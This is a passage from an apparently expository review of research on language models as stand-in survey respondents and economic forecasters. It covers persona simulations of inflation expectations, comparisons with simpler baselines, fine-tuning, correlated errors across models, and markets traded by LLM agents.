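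Direct instructions about trends work better. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave models six investor profiles, one of which described someone who believes that trends tend to persist. They measured extrapolation as the fraction of the latest return's deviation from average that the model expected to carry over. With the trend profile, this fraction rose as high as 0.88. At 0.88, an investor who sees a 6 percent return on a stock that averages 1 percent would expect 1 + 0.88 × 5 = 5.4 percent.

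Yee and Koh describe models without such profiles as too rational compared with people. But their baseline profile is an analytical investor who calculates expected values and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, so some of this rationality came from the instructions. Yee and Koh did not include a contrarian profile.

Profiles can produce the missing types of forecaster, but the researcher has to know each type's share already. To build the imaginary population, a researcher would tell 40 agents to follow trends, 30 to expect no pattern and 30 to expect reversals. The result would match the population because the researcher copied the proportions into the prompts, so the model would add nothing to what the survey had established.

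### Right effects, wrong distributions

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* covers nine experiments in operations management, including the demand-forecasting experiment in which models reacted less than people to the latest figures. Others involve decisions such as how much stock to order or how high to set the minimum price in an auction. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, all without extended reasoning. Each model generated as many responses as the human study had collected.

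The models usually reproduced the main effect of each experiment. For example, they set a higher minimum price when more bidders took part, as people did. But the spread of their answers was often wrong. Even strong commercial models missed extreme answers and the separate peaks that appear when people fall into groups.

An effect can be easier to detect when responses vary too little. Suppose 50 people in each of two conditions order stock, the averages differ by 1 unit, and individual orders have a standard deviation of 5. The difference divided by its standard error is 1 / (5 × √(2/50)) = 1, too small to distinguish from chance. If a model's orders show the same difference but have a standard deviation of only 1, the ratio is 5, and the effect looks very unlikely to be chance. A model can therefore replicate an effect even if its distribution of responses is badly wrong, and sometimes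 the wrong distribution makes the replication more likely to succeed.

The paper also tested two simple ways to narrow the gap. Asking the models to reason step by step moved their distributions closer to the human ones in some experiments and further away in others. Adjusting the temperature and related sampling settings helped more consistently, and some open models with the right settings matched or beat larger commercial models at their defaults. The paper measured the improvement by the Wasserstein distance. In the imaginary population, adding noise to the mean cut that distance from 1.44 to 0.64, but it produced no trend followers or contrarians who would give consistent answers to a second question.

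## Using models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Asking people what they expect is slow and expensive. Gligorić puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, and nobody can go back to last year and ask people what they expected then. Many researchers have therefore tried synthetic respondents, which are models prompted to answer as particular people would. If households overestimate inflation, a good stand-in has to overestimate it too.

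### Building a synthetic survey

Every quarter, the Bank of England asks a sample of UK residents how fast they think prices are rising and how fast they expect them to rise. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, simulated this survey with a language model. They gave the model a persona for each respondent, listing the person's gender, age, region, social class, income and housing situation. The prompt also included recent inflation rates for food, restaurants and cafes, energy, and everything else, followed by the survey question and instructions for answering it. They compared the model's answers with the human ones for the whole sample, for groups such as renters, and person by person. Some researchers also run each persona several times to separate the effect of the persona from the randomness of sampling.

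The model's training data must also exclude what happened next. Anesti and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose training data ended in September 2021, before British inflation peaked in October 2022. When they gave GPT models no price information, the reported inflation rate was about 3 percentage points higher for each later year of release. This difference appeared even among models with the same stated cutoff.

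Other researchers use a newer model and tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) shows why this is risky. A small Qwen3 model, told that it was June 2010, correctly answered that Donald Trump had not been elected president. But its written reasoning included the year of the election, 2016, and the conclusion that the respondent could not know about it yet.

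Rillo then asked models for inflation forecasts and economic risks as of June 2018 and June 2019. Neither "COVID-19" nor "pandemic" appeared in the replies set in 2018, but they appeared in 11.6 percent of Qwen3 8B's replies set in 2019, counting its reasoning. Rillo also reports a rate of 95.6 percent for a longer list of terms that includes "supply chain". That figure is much less informative because the same list matched 79.6 percent of the replies set in 2018, when supply chains were an ordinary worry.

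### Overreacting to food prices

People judge inflation largely by what they buy often, such as groceries, so a good stand-in should overreact to food prices. Anesti and colleagues tested this with Shapley values, which divide an answer among the pieces of information in the prompt. Suppose the only possible pieces are a food figure and an energy figure. If adding the food figure raises the model's answer by 4 points on its own and by 2 points when the energy figure is already there, food's Shapley value is the average, 3 points. GPT-3.5 was especially sensitive to food inflation, as people are.

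The layout of the prompt may explain part of this. Food, restaurants and cafes, and energy make up about 21 percent of the price index, so if inflation in all three rose by 10 points, overall inflation should rise by about 2 points. A model that averaged the four figures in the prompt would raise its answer by 7.5 points, and would seem to share the human bias without giving groceries any special weight. Anesti and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity to some prices changed abruptly at certain levels. They conclude that it lacked a consistent representation of how individual prices add up to inflation.

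The model's answers often differed between income groups, and between renters and owners, in ways that resembled the survey. But its answers for these groups were closer to official inflation than people's were, which is useful for forecasting but makes the model a worse stand-in for respondents.

### Right on average, too much alike

Rillo's main test used the Survey of Consumer Expectations, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions about 1,300 heads of household every month, each for up to a year. Rillo gave Llama 3 8B descriptions of 200 respondents and had the model forecast inflation and house prices as each of them in 13 consecutive months, usually after reading a local news article. The model's average inflation forecast followed the survey's well, with a correlation of 0.76, while the correlation for house prices was 0.47.

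The individual forecasts were much less realistic. Rillo calculated how much of the variation in them depends on who is answering and how much on the month.

| Share of variation explained by | People, inflation | People, house prices | Model, inflation | Model, house prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 47.2% | 52.3% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| The month | 1.8% | 3.0% | 36.9% | 63.8% |

Some people are persistently gloomy and others persistently cheerful, and these differences outweigh any movement over time. The model's personas mostly moved together. Even the 6.0 and 3.1 percent figures overstate how much the personas differ. If the personas had no lasting effect, their 13-month averages would still differ by chance, which would account for about 5 percent of the variation in inflation forecasts and 3 percent in house-price forecasts. For people, who had each answered at least five times,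 chance would account for at most about 20 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results.

The personas' descriptions had little effect on their inflation expectations. In the human survey, college graduates expected inflation 3.6 points lower than people who had stopped at high school, after allowing for age, income and gender. The model's personas showed no such difference. Men in the survey expected inflation 2.1 points lower than women did, but male personas expected it only 0.2 points lower than female ones.

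*Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, by Ami Dalloul and a co-author, found the same lack of variety (summarised by the co-author in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?*, Towards Data Science, 2026). In 2020, the median forecast was about 3 percent in both the New York survey and Llama 3's simulation. But 95 percent of the model's simulated households fell within a two-point range, while real answers ran from about −25 to 27 percent. Across three human surveys, 44 to 70 percent of respondents gave answers more than 3 points away from the most common one. Almost none of the answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were that far away.

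Anesti and colleagues matched the overall spread of human answers fairly well by adjusting the temperature. Each persona still matched the person it was based on only weakly, because a higher temperature only makes answers more random. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured how adding this kind of variety affects consistency in surveys of political attitudes. They raised the temperature, told the model that real people hold mixed views, or gave the personas life stories. With Qwen3.8-27B, personas that answered a question twice were then only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as people who answered it ten days apart. Over time, these personas would appear to change their opinions about twice as often as people do.

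Models simulate survey respondents better when they have more information about each person. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, gave simulated households personal characteristics, earlier expectations and posts from the social network X. They repeated two experiments, one on how economic shocks change forecasts of inflation and unemployment and one on house prices. They also forecast the answers to a 2025 consumer survey, which is the cleanest test because the results could not have been in the models' training data.

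The simulated distributions had shapes similar to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied less. When Lin and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, they found that respondents' earlier expectations mattered most for the distribution. This fits Rillo's finding that people's beliefs last, since a model that mostly repeats each person's previous answer will get much of the spread right. Lin and colleagues present their method as a complement to human surveys.

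### Whose preferences a model gives by default

A model prompted without a persona doesn't answer like the average person. Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, asked 1,272 Americans to rate stocks, bonds and cash from 1 to 5, and asked GPT-4 the same questions 150 times without giving it a persona. They divided the people into eight groups by gender, age and income, and matched each of GPT-4's replies to the group it most resembled. The closest match for 83 percent of the replies was young people with high incomes, who make up less than 30 percent of the population.

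Fedyk and colleagues suspected that the model assumes this identity when nobody gives it another. To check, they prompted the model with sample answers in which the groups' preferences were reversed, so that young high earners appeared to favour low-growth investments. The model's default answers changed to match.

When the prompts stated gender, age and income, the model's average ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with people's. This correlation covers three investments in eight groups, so it would be high even if the groups did not differ, as long as people and the model agreed on which investment was best. The direction of the differences is better evidence that the model reflects how groups differ. Among both people and personas, men rated stocks higher than women did, older respondents rated cash higher than younger ones did, and higher earners liked stocks more and cash less.

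GPT-4's personas were also too consistent. Someone who prefers stocks to bonds and bonds to cash should prefer stocks to cash. The model's answers followed this rule 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent for people.

Demographic details helped with investment preferences but hardly at all with Rillo's inflation forecasts. One reason may be that people often write about which kinds of people like shares, but seldom about what inflation rate a 50-year-old graduate expects.

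### Competing with simpler methods

A model is useful as a stand-in for survey respondents only if it adds something to what researchers can calculate without it. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. The questions came from a survey of American social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries.

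The lookup table correctly predicted 58.9 percent of individual answers on American attitudes. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did equally well, and a simple regression reached 62.2 percent. On values around the world, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time, and the models scored 14 to 22 percentage points lower when they gave single answers.

Accuracy is a slightly unfair test of a stand-in, because always giving the most common answer scores better than answering in the population's proportions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore also asked the models for a probability for each answer, and scored the probability they gave to the answer the person had actually chosen. The lookup table still did better, though only narrowly on American attitudes, where it typically gave that answer a probability of 44 percent and the best models gave it 43 percent.

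*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) gave the models much more information. For each of 32 tasks drawn from six American surveys, the prompt contained a household's demographics, its earlier behaviour or answers, and current economic conditions. The tasks covered spending, income, jobs, housing and expectations about the economy. Huang and colleagues compared the models with XGBoost, a standard program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained it separately on each task.

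For numerical answers, XGBoost's errors were 19 percent smaller than those of a forecast that assumes no change. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the 13 language models, had errors 12 percent smaller than the no-change forecast's, without any training on the tasks. On the three tasks about macroeconomic expectations, it ranked as high as XGBoost on average. None of the open models was more than 1 percent better than the no-change forecast. The models did no worse on answers published after their training data ended, so memorization probably doesn't explain their success.

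No model beat the no-change forecast at predicting the probabilities that people would state, for example for different rates of inflation. In the four ordinary tasks of this kind, 27 percent of people's answers were identical to their answers in the previous survey, and the models predicted changes in too many answers. Evidently, models can underestimate how persistent a person's beliefs are even if they overestimate the persistence of a number series.

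Large errors remained in other surveys. In one, people said how much of a permanent 10 percent rise in income they would spend or donate. The median answer was 5 percent, but the three strongest models predicted 30 to 40 percent. In another, about half of unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but these models predicted that 94 to 100 percent would be.

### When the persona decides too much

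Rillo's personas hardly affected the model's forecasts, but personas can affect answers to attitude surveys far too much. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) created 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the real participants.

They also estimated the typical answer for each profile from the human data. The table gives the variation explained by the persona as a fraction of the total variation in people's answers.

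| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the real participant's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Two people with the same profile often disagree, so even perfect predictions of the typical answer for every profile would have a correlation of only 0.44 with individual participants' answers. The models' answers have a correlation of 0.59 or 0.55 with the typical answers. If they contained no other information about the participants, their correlations with individual answers would be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24. The actual correlations are barely higher, so almost everything a synthetic answer reveals about a person comes from the group the person belongs to.

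Asking the same persona repeatedly reproduced only 12 percent of the variation among people that their profiles leave unexplained. The models also relied on whichever persona detail was closest in meaning to the question, usually personal values. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential detail, the next most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 questions.

Models can caricature the people they stand in for by exaggerating how closely opinions follow politics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in models' answers. Bang and colleagues found that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in models' answers as in people's. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of their three models, was the most extreme. Yee and Koh's trend-follower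 profile may also have produced a caricature.

The same habit could explain why personas affect the answers too much in one survey and too little in another. A question about immigration is close in meaning to a persona's values, so the values determine the answer. Being 45 or renting a flat doesn't suggest a number for next year's inflation, so the model falls back on the published figures it remembers. In both cases the model leaves out the differences among people who share a profile, which make up about four fifths of the variation in the European survey.

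### Asking for a distribution or adding a history

The easiest remedy is to ask the model what share of a group would choose each answer, instead of asking it to play one member at a time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the gap between the models' and people's distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For American attitudes, the gap fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. For values around the world, it fell from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04 for three of the models. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to produce a valid answer.

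This works well for a single question, but it cannot show which answers to different questions belong to the same person. The models also still exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

Another remedy is to give the model a person's earlier answers. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, compared personas based on seven demographic facts with ones based on about 175 answers from a survey of older Europeans. They tested both on questions about financial risk, financial knowledge and planning for the future. The demographic personas gave answers that clustered around the average, did too well on knowledge questions and rarely chose "don't know".

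Personas with a history resembled people more closely on all these points. In a separate test based on American respondents, both kinds of persona reproduced the finding that risk tolerance, knowledge and attention to the future each predict retirement savings. Only the personas with a history reproduced how these factors combine. They still gave too few extreme answers and knew too much about finance.

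Giving a model many of each person's earlier answers makes the simulated group more realistic, but it doesn't make the predictions for each person accurate. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites an experiment in which models received at least 500 earlier answers from each person. The correlation between the models' predictions and the person's actual answers was only 0.20.

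### Training on survey answers

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on about 100,000 survey answers, using low-rank adaptation, which Gao and colleagues had also used for stock returns. They excluded all tasks about policy changes and economic shocks from the training data. The table shows the model's errors on numerical tasks, scaled so that assuming no change gives an error of 1.

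| | Ordinary tasks | Policy and shock tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| After fine-tuning, average of 16 answers | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.79 |

On ordinary tasks, the small model overtook Fable 5.1. Its gains carried over to the policy tasks, as Huang and colleagues report, but its predictions there were still worse than assuming that households would not respond at all. Fine-tuning a larger version, Qwen3.6-27B, increased its errors on the policy tasks.

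Averaging 16 answers improves a forecast but makes a simulated population less varied than a real one. Suppose the answers of people with the same history follow a bell curve. A perfect imitator draws its answers at random from that curve, so its average error in predicting individual people's answers is 41 percent larger than if it always gave the middle value. A benchmark that scores errors therefore penalises the variety that a survey needs.

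Dalloul and the co-author wanted to restore that variety. They suspected that models repeat inflation figures they have memorized, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B to forget official inflation data and published survey averages. Before the training, 92 percent of its answers were identical, and none was more than 3 points away from the most common one. Afterwards, 43 percent were more than 3 points away, close to the 44 percent in the New York survey.

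Training a model to get inflation figures wrong could simply make it erratic about inflation, so the forgetting does not prove that memory caused the uniformity. One result reported by Towards Data Science gives some support to this explanation. In the model with the more realistic average, the most educated personas now expected the highest inflation, the opposite of the pattern among real people.

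### Stable differences and small human samples

Bang and colleagues gave each persona its own level of interest in politics, set of values, and issues on which it disagreed with its party, and kept these fixed from one question to the next. Personas that rarely followed politics disagreed with their party more often, as real people do. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match the totals for each party in a human survey.

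They measured error as the difference between the correlations among the model's answers to different questions and those in a human sample. In their main survey, Qwen3.8-27B's error was 1.68 with the new personas and at least 2.24 with ordinary personas made about as consistent as people. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10, so the new personas removed about half of the error beyond that level.

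A researcher can also correct the model's average with a small human sample. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 households, and their average inflation forecast is 4.0 percent. The researcher also surveys 200 real people, whose average forecast is 6.0 percent, while the model's average for the same 200 is 4.2 percent. The model is 1.8 points too low for this group, so the researcher adds 1.8 to 4.0 and gets a corrected estimate of 5.8 percent. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) studies how best to combine simulated and human responses.

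The gain depends on the correlation r between the model's answers and those of the people it imitates. If synthetic answers far outnumber human ones and the two are weighted optimally, the variance of the estimated survey average falls by a fraction r². Suchecki and Florès found an r of about 0.28 for attitudes, which would cut the variance by 8 percent. The 200 people would then give as precise an estimate as about 217 people without the model. With an r of 0.20, they would match 208, so nearly all of the information about the average still comes from the people.

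A correction for the whole population can also make estimates for some groups worse. If a model is 3 points too low for men and 1 point too high for women, it is 1 point too low on average. Adding 1 point to every answer fixes the average but doubles the error for women. Tigre and Souto report that in one of Krsteski and colleagues' tests, the correction raised the error for women by 58.5 percent and lowered it for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7 percent.

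The correction also cannot repair an unrepresentative human sample. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which whether a person responded depended on the answer they would have given, as when people worried about prices are more willing to talk about them. In these simulations, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2 percent of cases.

### Uses that survive

Synthetic respondents are most useful before a survey begins. Gligorić suggests using them to try out new questions, redesign a questionnaire and decide whom to ask in what order. This is an inexpensive way to find confusing questions, and people still supply the final answers. Suchecki and Florès also consider synthetic respondents suitable for exploring the likely direction of results and comparing broad groups.

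Comparisons between groups are doubtful when models stand in for respondents. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng used models to find the group with the strongest views on a question, the models picked the wrong group in at least half of the cases. They also exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold.

Using models to predict average effects is more promising, since they usually reproduced the main effects in the operations experiments, but it is unreliable for expectations. Dalloul and a co-author simulated an experiment in which people forecast inflation, received information such as the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, and forecast again. People lowered their forecasts after receiving such information. The original Llama 3 changed its forecasts by nearly the same amount whatever information it received, even if it had nothing to do with inflation. Only one of the two versions trained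 to forget inflation data responded differently to different information.

In *Effects of Information Treatments on Household Inflation Expectations in Indonesia*, Utama, Andina and Oktavia used GPT-4 to simulate 5,400 Indonesian households and studied how information changes their inflation forecasts. A central bank relying on such a result would need at least a small experiment with real people to know whether the effect size was right.

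Synthetic respondents are least suitable for counting people with unusual beliefs. In the New York survey, one in ten answers put next year's inflation at 15 percent or more. If a bank used these models to estimate how many households expect prices to run out of control, most of the models would produce an estimate of zero.

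## Many forecasts from similar models

Averaging 16 answers from one fine-tuned model made its forecasts of household behaviour more accurate because the random parts of the answers' errors largely cancelled out. Averaging does not remove an error that all 16 answers share. Similarly, investors' mistakes about a stock mostly offset one another when people misjudge it in different ways, but the mistakes add up if everyone asks chatbots that put too much weight on last month's return.

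### What ten forecasts are worth

Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of:

σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

For independent forecasters r is 0, and the variance is σ²/N. A correlated group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

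Ten forecasters with r = 0.7 are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula leaves out constant bias. If ten models all put the chance of a rise 10 points too high on every question, the bias doesn't affect the correlation, and their average is still 10 points too high.

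### Three models on the same questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured r for forecasts of real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a single probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. All the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error is the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

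The error correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro gives. The result does not come from memorized answers, because the average correlation was 0.78 when Spiro left out 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty.

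Some of this correlation would exist between any two good forecasters. If two people both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors are identical on every flip, although neither has made a mistake. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If nobody could have done better than the community, about half of the variance in the models' errors was unavoidable. In that case, the avoidable half has a correlation of about 0.5 between models, so three models from different companies are still worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

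Spiro also asked whether the models' errors resemble people's. He calculated the average error for each question topic, separately for questions that resolved before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A positive average means forecasters gave "yes" too high a probability overall.

| Topic | Questions before / after | Models' bias (points) | People's bias before | People's bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
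| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The models' column correlates at 0.87 with people's errors before ChatGPT and at −0.28 with their errors afterwards. Five data points per correlation are too few to support Spiro's conclusion that the models inherited biases people already had. Even the 0.87 narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, and leaving out technology, which contributes 16 questions to the earlier period, lowers it to 0.55. Spiro also tested the drop from 0.87 to −0.28 and found that it could easily be due to chance.

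Another, simpler reason for the resemblance is that people and models forecast the same events, so the same outcomes affect both sets of errors. If fewer technological breakthroughs happened in those years than anyone could reasonably have expected, both would seem too optimistic about technology, whether or not one had learned from the other. About three quarters of the questions in this comparison resolved before ChatGPT, so the models' column probably reflects mostly the same outcomes as people's earlier errors.

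Many Metaculus questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date. A forecaster who says yes to them too readily expects too much change, which is a different bias from extrapolating a trend.

### Do models project recent events too far?

A forecaster who overextrapolates would expect a country with three violent months to have a fourth, or a team on a winning run to keep winning, more often than past data justify. The available studies mostly find other errors.

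*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on whether conflicts would escalate. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o never predicted an escalation and missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. An event that happens 4 percent of the time is rarely the best guess, so these misses are weak evidence against the model. In countries with a medium amount of news coverage, a simple regression that used eleven numbers about recent conflict and no country names scored 0.41 on a measure that combines missed escalations and false alarms, compared with 0.39 for Llama and 0.36 for GPT-4o. Projecting recent counts forward would therefore have improved the models' forecasts slightly.

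In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 labelled the coming month in each of five countries as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. It was right 75 percent of the time in Sudan and 17 percent in Somalia. But the Sudan scores are exactly what a model would get by using the same label every month. Giving GPT-4 retrieved documents did not help, and its accuracy for Iran fell from 47 to 34 percent.

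Recent news can make forecasts worse for reasons closer to extrapolation. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news improved some forecasts and harmed others, and it lists recency bias and reliance on rumours among the causes of the harm. Because news articles are not a series of outcomes with a known frequency, this finding cannot show how much weight the latest events deserved.

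Football offers cleaner data, since models could not have memorized the results of the 2026 World Cup before it took place. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) found that frontier models predicted fewer than the 27 draws that occurred and fewer than the 303 goals scored. Neither shortfall is necessarily a bias, because a model that picks the most likely outcome of every match will underpredict both draws and goals. About a quarter of the 104 matches were draws, but a draw is seldom the most likely result of a match. If goals arrive at random and two teams are expected to score 2.1 and 0.8 goals, the most likely score is 2–0, which has fewer goals than the expected total of 2.9.

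The models mostly followed the betting market. Backing the side that the bookmakers' handicap favoured would have been right in 64.4 percent of matches. Claude was the only model to do better, with 66.3 percent, a difference of two matches. A majority vote of the models reached 65.4 percent, so combining them did not improve on Claude alone. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) similarly found that four models made similar predictions and could not beat the market, although they differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy and in how carefully they bet. Both papers cover the same matches, so their results are not independent.

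None of these studies varied the recent record while keeping everything else fixed. A researcher could do this with invented histories, such as 40 months with strikes in ten of them. If a model was told that the months were independent but still gave a higher forecast when the strikes were moved to the latest months, it would be projecting recent frequencies too far.

### Three models that all say buy

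Trading signals can show whether models lean in the same direction as well as make the same errors. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. All three made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. The models all said Buy in 97.0 percent of these cases when markets were calm, and in 95.6 percent after the Nasdaq-100 index fell.

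A forecast counted as right if the price had moved in the predicted direction about a month later. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. If three independent voters are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. At the models' average accuracy of 60.1 percent, this formula gives 64.9 percent, but the models' majority was right 59.9 percent of the time.

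The correlation mostly follows from the agreement, because two models that make the same call are either both right or both wrong. The 97 percent figure also overstates the agreement, because Zhang counted only Buys and Sells and so left out days when a model held. DeepSeek issued 205 Sells in 746 calls, but almost none fell on a day when both other models made a call.

The pattern is closer to steady optimism than to extrapolation. After a fall, the share of Buys dropped from 100 to 98 percent for Claude, from 97 to 88 percent for Gemini, and from 82 to 68 percent for DeepSeek. Trend followers would also become less bullish, but Claude hardly changed. Zhang's own calls were even more one-sided, with 830 Buys out of 833. The data come from one market over nine months, and monthly returns that start a day apart overlap almost entirely, so there are far fewer independent tests than calls.

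Models can also pick up the same error from the same document. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 19 models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The analysts were bullish in 72 percent of the reports and bearish in only 26 reports. Each report opened with the analyst's rating. GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst 94.6 percent of the time when that rating was included and 87.4 percent when Hu and Zhao removed it. For GPT-4 the figures were 95.9 and 89.5 percent. GPT-5 and GPT-4 must therefore have agreed with each other on at least 90 percent of the reports with the rating, but could have differed on up to 23 percent without it.

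Hu and Zhao then replaced the rating with a false one chosen at random, which GPT-5 adopted in 34 percent of reports. If GPT-5 had ignored the sentence, it would have matched the false rating about 6 percent of the time, because its rating differed from the analyst's in 13 percent of reports and it had two alternatives to choose from. The other models adopted the false rating in 11 to 60 percent of reports, and small models were not consistently worse than large ones.

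Following the analysts did not help with forecasting. Hu and Zhao labelled each stock by its later return, with 30 percent bullish, 30 percent bearish and 40 percent neutral. The analysts were right 33 percent of the time, and so were most models given the analyst's rating. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40 percent of the time. Deleting every sentence with strongly opinionated words raised the best model's accuracy to 38 percent.

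### Markets made of models

A shared belief can also move the price that everyone is forecasting. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a market that reliably produces bubbles among people. Twenty traders start with cash and four shares each. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per round, averaging 0.7, and cash earns 5 percent interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14, which equals 0.7/0.05, so a share is worth 14 in every round.

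*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in almost the same market, but with 20 rounds instead of 30. Each market contained copies of a single model. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, measured as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Traders | 30-round market | 20-round market |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
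| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.0 |

Henning and colleagues conclude that models trade close to fundamental value and should not stand in for people. Ouyang and Sui conclude that models reproduce human bubbles. Their figures conflict less than their conclusions, because even the worst model was only about half as far from the fundamental value of 14 as people were. Bubble size also depends heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 and its successor, Llama 3.3, are at opposite ends of the table.

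The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, though, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o priced the share well in one experiment and badly in the other. Knowing the true value can't fully explain it either, because Ouyang and Sui told the models that a share was worth 14. The prompts differed in other ways, and chance may have played a part. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets for each model, and when they mixed six models in one market, two runs stayed near 14 and one produced a bubble.

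Ouyang and Sui found that their agents extrapolated. When the latest return was 1 point higher, agents raised their forecast of the next return by 0.12 points and of the return over ten rounds by 0.61 points. The agents expected the trend to fade, since ten returns of 0.12 would add up to 1.2, but Ouyang and Sui read the results as a bias that grows with the horizon. Forecasting further rises also isn't always a mistake here, because agents that expect a rise submit more buy orders, which pushes up the price. Many agents wrote that the share was overvalued but that they planned to sell it to a later buyer.

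Instructions changed the outcome more reliably. With the ordinary prompt, the price was about 17. Telling every agent to chase momentum raised it to 22.3, and telling them to give less weight to recent trends and more to the fundamental value lowered it to 15.4. The increase is far too large to be chance, but the decrease is less certain because Ouyang and Sui tried calming instructions for twenty different habits, some of which could appear to work by chance. Telling agents to rely more on the fundamental value also works best when somebody knows that value, which is rarely true of a real share.

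### Private signals and shared news

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) found less herding among language models than among people. Their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, repeats with models an experiment first run with 32 financial professionals. An asset is worth 0 or 100, and each trader sees earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The professionals bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 46 to 51 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment. Four models from 2024 and 2025 did so in 61 to 97 percent of decisions on average, and never traded with the majority against their own signal.

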